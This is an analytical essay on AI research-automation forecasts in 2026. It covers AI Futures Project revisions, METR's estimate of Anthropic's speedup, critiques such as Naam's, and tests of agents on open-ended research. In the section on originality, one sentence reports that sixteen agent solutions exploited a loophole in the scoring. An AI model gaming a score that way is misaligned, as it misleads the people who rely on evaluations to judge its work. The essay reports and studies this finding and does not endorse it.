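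They set r at 1, which means each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. For the last quantity, they used the historical relation between compute and index scores, in which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. A doubling of software efficiency should therefore also add about 4.5 points. For the pace to hold, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point on the index.

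The available evidence suggested less. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave no help at the start of that period and multiplied research labour by four at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9% to labour. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also covers only labour. With an exponent of 0.55, a 9% gain in labour raises research output by less than 5%. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was strengthening.

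The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. With Epoch AI's tenfold estimate of software progress, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9%. With the 2.5-fold estimate, the threshold would be 18%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

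Staff at Anthropic have since reported an uplift of about 12, three times the Mythos Preview figure from roughly six months earlier. If the index rose at about 15 points a year over that period, each point raised the uplift by 15%, which is right at the threshold. If the index rose 1.9 times as fast, as METR's estimate suggests, each point raised it by only about 8%. So even the most generous surveys do not clearly show a self-sustaining loop. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster doesn't show one either, because the company's staff and compute were growing at the same time.

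The autumn's figures are more informative about compute. A software progress speedup of 2.4 is already above the ceiling of 2 implied by equal weights and a σ of 0.5. If the labour uplift really is 12, that speedup implies a σ of about 0.66 and a ceiling of about 4, not far above the present pace. If staff overstate their gains and the true uplift is below about 6, σ is above 1 and there is no ceiling. METR's own range for the acceleration gives software progress speedups from 1.5 to 4.2, which could fit a σ below 0.5 or above 1. METR did not find a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, which is mild evidence for the higher values of σ. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, and a shortage would show most clearly once AI labour had grown far more than the chip supply.

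## What do the models forecast after the 2026 evidence?

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, and the dates moved earlier each time. Until August its headline dates were mostly for the Automated Coder (AC), but in November they were for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is harder to build. A 2027 date for SAR is therefore a much bolder claim than a 2027 date for AC.

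| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Since August, the forecasters have assumed for all their dates that nobody deliberately slows development. Before that, they had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown, so a small part of the change between April and August may come from settling that question.

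The December 2025 model had moved the dates later. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that his median had moved from 2027 to 2029, a smaller shift than the headline result's move to 2031. He was also eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation, to compare with the model's predictions. METR's assessment of Anthropic provided such data within a year.

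### The revisions of April and August

In April the AI Futures Project mainly reacted to faster growth in METR's time horizons. METR had released a new version of its test suite, and the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks AC requires, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

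A plain exponential trend gives a rough estimate of how much these changes shorten the forecast. Getting from two hours to one work-year takes about ten doublings, or 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months. Both reductions are smaller under the superexponential trend in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and his median moved by about a year and a half.

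FutureSearch gave the latest dates in the April 2025 forecast. It notes that the AI 2027 forecasters had been drifting towards its 2032 forecast until this update, when Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" by about 18 months. Forecasts that rely heavily on a short trend will shift like this whenever a few new data points are added.

The August update added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and moved the medians by much less. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives the spread around them, which is more interesting.

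| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters largely agreed about how soon AC could arrive, but their late dates spanned forty years. The model has no separate branch for a missing insight that blocks the automation of coding, so that possibility would show up in the late dates. Kokotajlo's forecast allowed for it very little, while Lifland's allowed for it a lot.

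Both Lifland and Halstead had adjusted the model's forecasts to be later. Halstead thought its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland noted that in April 2025 his personal median for a superhuman coder (SC) had been 2030, while the model's had been December 2028, and that 2030 now looked more accurate. He therefore set his forecast later than the model's again to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before. This was sensible, but the next surprise pointed to earlier dates.

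### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use the many dated predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario as another forecasting method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they apply that pace to the rest of the scenario. The 21 months from its publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32 months, so the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in compute and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

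The measures behind the single grade differed widely. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025. The best score rose from 72% at the time of the prediction to 74.5% at the deadline, only a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation with AI 2027's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph originally shared.

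The grade also depends on how one averages. Averages over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors considered the second approach worse. By July, new data had raised the main figure to about 75%, and in August they put the range at 70 to 90%. Part of the August increase may be an artefact of dropping the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing one on SWE-bench.

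At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August median one month earlier to account for this. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but its mid-2026 prediction that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute had apparently not come true.

### Why the speedup looked so far behind

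The measure that matters most for a two-stage forecast is how much AI is speeding up software research, and the scenario authors' own estimate of it lagged badly in every round of grading. A critic who writes the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this speedup had made only 17% of the predicted progress. The critic argued that the 65% grade mostly reflected things not directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of frontier laboratories had since overtaken the prediction. Customers pay for work they find useful, but revenue is a very indirect measure of research speed.

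The uplift figure was low mostly because, after publishing the scenario, the authors decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

As an invented example, suppose forecasters first believed that the software progress speedup was 1.10 and would reach 1.30 within a year. They later conclude that it started at 1.03 and reached 1.13. The speedup rose by 0.10, half the predicted 0.20. But on the original path, 1.13 is only 15% of the way from 1.10 to 1.30. Both comparisons show that the forecast was too optimistic, but the 15% combines the overestimated starting point with slower progress than predicted since then. The August update acknowledges that this makes "pace" a less natural way to describe uplift than the other measures.

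### The surprise of November

Lifland and colleagues published their November revision five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, they calculated an overall progress speedup of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. Progress on this measure had been far behind the *AI 2027* scenario and was now five months ahead of it.

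Research at Anthropic did not change that much in three months. METR's estimate covers growth since October 2025, so if it is right, much of the acceleration had already happened when the group made its August forecast, and the group underestimated it. METR also used a new method and had data that outsiders lacked.

All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved about a year earlier, and Lifland's about three years earlier. Lifland now thinks SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, though he had recently given AC, the easier milestone, a one-in-ten chance of arriving by the middle of that year. The forecasters posted the analysis quickly because they thought it urgent, warned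 that it could contain modelling errors, and called for a pause in frontier development or at least a much slower pace.

They used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
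| Extending software research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

**Research taste.** This simplified version of the AI Futures Model assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. For example, suppose AI is level with a median researcher and must match the best in a thousand, who is about three standard deviations better. At an invented rate of four standard deviations a year, this takes nine months. If AI starts one standard deviation lower, it takes a year. The model's forecast is July 2027 or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters.

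**Labour uplift.** The latest date comes from assuming that self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially. The forecasters think an exponential may be too slow because it ignores how automation speeds up further progress. They also think staff may be exaggerating their uplift, which would partly offset that error.

Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks at each level of automation over time. Claude "led" under 1% of them in February and 26% in August, and an S-shaped curve through those two figures would reach 99% around June 2027. People still supervise the work Claude leads, so a later date for SAR is consistent with the trend. But two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and the last tasks may be much harder than the curve implies.

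Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have raised research uplift by more than the one before. If staff reported their own uplift accurately, extending this trend gives a forecast of December 2027. If AI was providing no meaningful help a year ago, the forecast is July, because the whole rise then took place within twelve months and the trend is steeper.

**Davidson's toy model** predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more chips. The evidence doesn't establish whether the returns to software research are high enough for that, so this model is the least informative of the six.

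Lifland and colleagues ran the existing AI Futures Model, discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate, and recorded when the rest reached SAR. The median date was only three months after they published. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The model also includes the further acceleration that the simple extrapolations leave out.

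Adding a second condition, that the speedup was 1.2 in May 2026, makes the forecast date later. Under both conditions, the part of the speedup that AI adds rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is slower than the typical growth in simulations selected only for reaching 1.7 in November.

### How much should one estimate move a forecast?

The filtered model's February date is the least convincing result, because it relies on a model that had just failed an important test. When an observation is very unlikely under a model, filtering keeps only the most extreme simulations, which tend to have the fastest growth. If the observation came from something the model describes badly, the simulations that happen to match it are a poor guide to what follows. An analysis of possible causes of the error in both the model's parameters and its structure, described as highly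 preliminary, reached no strong conclusions.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for all causes corresponds to AI-driven speedups of about 1.24 to 2.6. Suppose that METR's range is an 80% interval, and that the August forecast had a median speedup of 1.25 (the real median may differ) and a 4% chance of at least 1.7. Averaging the forecast and the measurement, weighted by their precision on a logarithmic scale of the speedup minus 1, gives a best estimate of about 1.4. If the August forecast should have given a 15% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7, the estimate rises to about 1.5.

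The METR estimate is a good reason to expect faster progress, but not the full jump to 1.7 unless other evidence supports it. Some other evidence does support it, including Anthropic's automation levels and the rising self-reports, but nearly all of it comes from one company, and several of the methods use METR's estimate as an input. The six dates clustered around late 2027 are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

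For a missing insight, the November revision mainly affects T, the length of stage one. In the worked example, if software progress speeds up tenfold in stage two, shortening stage one from three years to one cuts the median wait from 3.7 years to 1.9. But the revision forecasts SAR's arrival by extending trends from today's methods, and someone who thinks AI lacks an insight it needs for research has a reason to doubt that those trends will continue.

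### Ramez Naam's objection from real tasks

The strongest published case against the short forecasts is Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real research tasks with the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds a time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the AI used.

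Forecasters can convert a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, because each doubling of the horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points. Naam calculates that this conversion overstates the real horizon 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, and that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates it more than 100-fold. METR had warned that an expert might do some of its tasks up to ten times as fast as the programmers it timed, but these gaps are larger.

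A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by 20 months if real horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons have recently. That is a long delay for a forecast of SAR in 2027 but not for one in the 2030s. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies.

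Some of the difference comes from choosing an 80% success rate. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles, OpenAI's published success rates for two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks imply the following horizons.

| OpenAI's agents on real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

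The October figure at 80% happens to match Naam's. On these numbers, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the horizon at 80% barely moved. METR's tests had put the 50% horizon at about 14 hours by the summer, so the gap at 50% is at least sixfold, within the tenfold difference METR had warned about. The estimates are crude because most of them fall outside the range of task lengths they are based on, and because changes in what researchers delegate also affect them.

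The required success rate depends on the milestone. A researcher who checks the results can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. A SAR must work without human researchers, so it has to be reliable or catch its own mistakes. A ten-step project with an 80% chance of success at each step succeeds only 11% of the time if nobody fixes the failures. Naam's data are therefore better evidence against SAR in 2027 than against a large speedup today.

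Earlier in 2026, by contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at a factor of two or three. Redwood Research did not think the gap was growing quickly. It also estimated that horizons at 50% success were around 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. A company can therefore get very different horizons by selecting different work. OpenAI's later data are better evidence on the size of the gap for ordinary tasks, but this difference between kinds of task helps explain how benchmark scores and real usefulness can grow at such different rates.

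Naam's figures also make the 12-fold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff harder to accept. Kokotajlo puts AC at a coding uplift of 20, less than one doubling away from 12 if both measured the same thing. OpenAI's agents fail more than half of their two- to four-hour tasks, so they do not look that close to replacing every programmer. They may be worse than Anthropic's internal models, but Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam calls on the company to release it and criticises its redactions in METR's report.

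He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They do not determine how much AI contributed. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, which had ruled out extra computing power, concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The two analyses may count different inputs, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff while its training runs keep growing at the same rate. Settling this would require the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

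### Other forecasters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the November updates went in the right direction, but that many people should have made them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

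Two researchers with long records in forecasting AI have gone further in public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but this naive extrapolation is not necessarily her own median forecast. Mother Jones describes Christiano's warning as an outlier even among people worried about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. It also notes that this community is small (Christiano and Cotra are married), so several members changing their minds at once, after the same report, does not count as independent evidence.

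The track record of forecasts outside this community doesn't support long timelines either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but taking their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have worked well.

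Todd's scores and the grading of *AI 2027* together suggest that progress has been faster than most forecasters expected but somewhat slower than in the scenario. Neither tests a forecast of when AI will no longer need human researchers, because that depends on reliability and judgement as well as the benchmark scores and revenue that forecasters can check now.

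## Would faster research find a new paradigm, or only improve the present one?

METR and the AI companies have measured how much AI speeds up work on today's kind of model. Forecasters have argued only in prose that this speedup would carry over to the search for a missing insight. The direct evidence comes from small tests of AI agents on open-ended research.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo made the argument for carry-over in December 2025, in the post where the AI Futures Project introduced its model. It has three steps:

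1. Today's methods may lack continual learning and data efficiency, although human level in both could be only a few years away.
2. AI research may not need either of them. Kokotajlo thought it "quite plausible" that far larger versions of current systems, trained on many more and much longer practice tasks, could automate all or almost all of it.
3. Once automation has made research dramatically faster, paradigm shifts of this sort will start to happen soon after.

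He hedged the first two steps but stated the third as a plain prediction, without giving a reason or a number. The model in the same post does not compute the third step, because its equations turn research effort into software efficiency without distinguishing between kinds of ideas.

In the two-branch example, the second step sets the correlation to zero, so stage one is equally short and the speedup equally large whether or not an insight is missing. The third step requires either a large speedup or a nearby insight. With T = 3 and a median of 10.4 human-pace years to the insight, 7.4 human-pace years remain when stage one ends, so finding the insight within another year requires a speedup of 7.4. If the insight is five human-pace years away, two remain and a speedup of 2 is enough. Predicting that the insight comes "soon after" is therefore much easier for someone who thinks, as Kokotajlo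 did, that human-level continual learning might be a few years away anyway.

He forecast a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050, so he could have given at most a 6% chance to automated research failing to find a necessary insight by then.

His alternative was a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the time-horizon trend. To use invented figures, suppose the chance is 10% a year and AI needs ten more doublings of its time horizon, at four months each. The trend alone would take 40 months, with a 30% chance of a new paradigm in that time. If one arrived after a year and halved the doubling time, the total would fall to 26 months.

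A new paradigm of this kind shortens stage one, but AI would have reached the milestone without it. If a necessary insight is missing, the trend stops short of the milestone, and the length of the stall depends on the yearly chance of finding that insight. AI's help would raise that chance, which in the worked example is about 6.5% at human pace and about 18% with a threefold speedup.

### Why the speedup might carry over

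Testing a new kind of AI involves writing the code, getting it running on the chips, launching experiments and reading the results. AI can speed up these steps whatever idea is being tested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI will be especially good at writing a fast implementation of an architecture from a precise description, because it can compare the result with a slow version known to be correct. That could help unusual designs more than familiar ones, since researchers may drop a promising design if it is too hard to run efficiently.

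The benefit depends on how much of the search is engineering. Suppose AI makes engineering ten times as fast and speeds up nothing else. If engineering takes half of researchers' time, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the search for a new paradigm is 20% engineering and 80% working out what to try, it becomes 1.2 times as fast, and the median wait in the example falls from 10.4 years to 9.1. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster.

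AI could replace some of the thinking needed to find a new paradigm by testing many more ideas. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model, and that the agent ran 700 experiments. If each AI idea is a tenth as likely as a human researcher's to contain the missing insight, but AI can test thirty times as many ideas, AI would still be expected to find the insight about three times as fast.

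This works only if the ideas differ from one another and an experiment that needs little compute can show which one is right. Karpathy's agent had an easy case because it worked on a small model and had a score to improve.

### What AI can check for itself

Writing for Redwood Research in spring 2026, Greenblatt proposed an explanation for why AI does so much better on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. He argued that the AI can write tests and keep improving its solution against them. Because the tests catch its mistakes, an occasional bad decision does little harm. He tried his own system on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, and judged that the AI had done the equivalent of 3 to 12 months.

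He also gave the system an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. The system made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was not very good at finding ideas or deciding which ones to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the AI can't easily check its own work, even if the company can still check it for training. Most research at AI companies already has this problem, because checking a result may take an expensive experiment, or someone may need judgement to choose the idea and interpret the outcome. He also thought that AI's taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, and that AI was at least several years from using scarce compute as well as the best researchers do. The preliminary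 P-Zero results from August suggest that taste has improved faster than he thought, but they too came from tasks with checkable answers.

A new paradigm is among the hardest kinds of research to check, because its results come late. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and most of that time went into scaling up. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects most of the work on a new paradigm to come before it can do anything important that language models can't. An agent that keeps a change only when a score goes up would probably discard such an idea early.

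Greenblatt thinks a big enough advantage on checkable work could make up for poor research taste. If AI could do such tasks a trillion times faster and cheaper than people, he would expect research to speed up massively, perhaps through improvements found in small experiments. He also thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a lot. But such research improves the present paradigm, so progress overall could speed up a lot while the search for a missing insight hardly got faster.

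If checking is the obstacle, m is lower in the new-paradigm branch and T stays the same. With T = 3, lowering m from 3 to 1.5 reduces the chance of finding the insight within ten years from 80% to 59%.

### Agents on open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

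The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done essentially all the engineering, including repairing crashed GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones.

They did badly once those hypotheses failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, concluded that no solution of the kind existed, and wrote a paper saying so with about 110 hours left. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

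This is a bad sign for carry-over, because a search for a missing insight consists mostly of failed attempts, and progress depends on what the researcher does after each one. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which models, including Opus 4.8, played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they had learned, but did not improve even after 30 attempts. Kokotajlo's idea that large file systems could make up for AI's lack of continual learning depends on such notes being useful. He also counted on regular updates to the model's weights, which neither experiment tried.

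In a repeat of the second task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on the company's own agent software, failed in much the same ways. It found a real dataset, where the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it spent its money in just over two days and left almost 100 hours of its allotted time unused.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median predicted chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections surprised few of the collaborators. But of the eleven who answered another question, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

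The set of models tested is a larger limitation. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. Since then, companies have released stronger models, and one OpenAI researcher has credited Codex with key insights. But McCandlish reads METR's findings as showing that AI still could not make the most important contributions alone.

Other tests in 2026 also found little originality. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts at a task. Most combined established techniques. At most three contained a new idea, which was to use familiar components in an unexpected way, while sixteen exploited a loophole in the scoring. But the tasks rewarded higher scores, so the agents had little reason to be original if a standard technique would do.

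In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions within an area described in one or two sentences, and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so their marks are weak evidence.

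AI's ideas can also look more original than they turn out to be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test in which judges rated a language model's ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on researchers' ideas higher. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the review reports no later repeat of the test.

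The review also reports that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. *rTaste* (2026) cites similar evidence that agents' ideas stay close to the papers they start from. It also cites studies in which automated judges matched experts' preferences only partly, or little better than chance. Both findings weaken the argument that faster research would find a new paradigm by making it easier to explore many ideas. If a thousand AI researchers draw on the same hundred ideas, another thousand add very little, and without a reliable judge a laboratory has to test every idea to find the good one.

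These tests measure ordinary originality over days, and several lack a human baseline. They could not have shown that AI is unable to find a new paradigm, because almost no human research project finds one either. They are most useful as a reason to estimate a lower m for open-ended work than benchmark scores or merged code would suggest.

### Sceptics and the replies to them

Byrnes rejects the carry-over argument more completely than Greenblatt does. He expects language models to remain ordinary productivity aids, like code editors, software libraries and Google. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that AI will become excellent at AI research through a kind of competence that works in every other field too. On this view, AI can't automate research until someone has found the missing insight, so stage one can't finish before stage two.

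In the two-branch example, that means m is close to 1. With T = 3 and m = 1.2, the chance of finding the insight within ten years is 53%, compared with 49% with no speedup.

The estimate is that AI had made software progress at Anthropic about 2.4 times as fast by October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with calling AI an ordinary tool. But the estimate is about progress on language models, which Byrnes thinks are the wrong kind of AI, so it doesn't test his claim about the search for a different kind.

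Another part of his view points towards a larger m. He thinks the next paradigm will need so little compute that a researcher might train a model on ten ordinary data-centre GPUs. In that case, the chip shortage that could hold back research on language models would matter much less, and AI researchers could run many small experiments, though they would still need to recognise a promising result.

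A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that any new paradigm would first appear in a weaker form, which developers would combine with language models. The commenter points out that modern language models took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. They expect someone to automate large parts of AI research with an early version of the new paradigm on a much bigger cluster before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If this is right, the insight would come in stages, and each stage would make AI more helpful in finding the next.

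Other sceptics find it implausible that an AI that can't learn as a child does would discover the algorithm for human-like learning, which people have sought for most of a century. This objection isn't decisive, because engineers routinely design machines that can do things the engineers can't. It is much stronger if research itself requires the missing ability, and the agents that did not change course after repeated rejections are some evidence that it does. In this correlated case, T = 6 and m = 1.5 give a ten-year chance of 55%.

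Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are well-known critics of language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Accepting either view raises the probability that an insight is missing, which the example sets at 0.4. But someone could accept either view and still think language models will help find that insight.

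### Forecasts with numbers

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for a given time will last about as long again. Transformers arrived nine years ago, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives 16 years for an advance as large as deep learning.

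In the law's usual mathematical form, the chance of the next advance within s years is s/(t + s), where t is the time since the last one. This gives a 25% chance within a third of t, which matches his figures of three years and five. He expects AI's own contribution to shorten the wait further, but does not calculate by how much. The last column below includes this effect, using T = 3 and m = 3, and the third row adds an older advance from his list.

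| Advance as large as | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years, no speedup | Chance within ten years, with speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% | 73% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 38% | 60% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 14% | 29% |

The size of the missing insight matters more than the speedup. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which would rule out the bottom row. But his list also includes the chain-of-thought methods of 2024. An advance of that size would have a median wait of two years, and many people would not call it a new paradigm. Lindy's law also gives long waits a substantial probability. Even in the first row, there is a 25% chance that the wait at human pace exceeds 27 years. The speedup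 column is probably a little generous, because Alexander's rule already allows for a field that keeps gaining researchers.

In the autumn 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated the base rate more directly, at roughly one breakthrough every ten years large enough to break the trend in automating software engineering. If any such breakthrough were enough for AGI, there would be a 63% chance of one within ten years at human pace. If only one in three supplied what AGI needs, the mean wait would be 30 years and the ten-year chance would be 28%, rising to 55% with T = 3 and m = 3. The one-in-three figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

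Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he allows that it could take longer. He also expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence within two years. With T = 3 and m = 3, his range would shrink to 3.7–10.3 years, though he would not accept that value of m.

All of these conversions assume that laboratories spend the extra research capacity on looking for the insight. Alexander thinks they won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, and expects companies to pursue every available approach but commit fully only when scaling stalls. Suppose AI triples a laboratory's research output, but the share it spends on radical alternatives falls from 6% to 2% because agents do better on work that can be scored. The search for the insight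 then goes no faster. Cheap AI labour could instead raise that share, since a laboratory that can test an unlikely idea for a few thousand dollars has less reason to ignore it.
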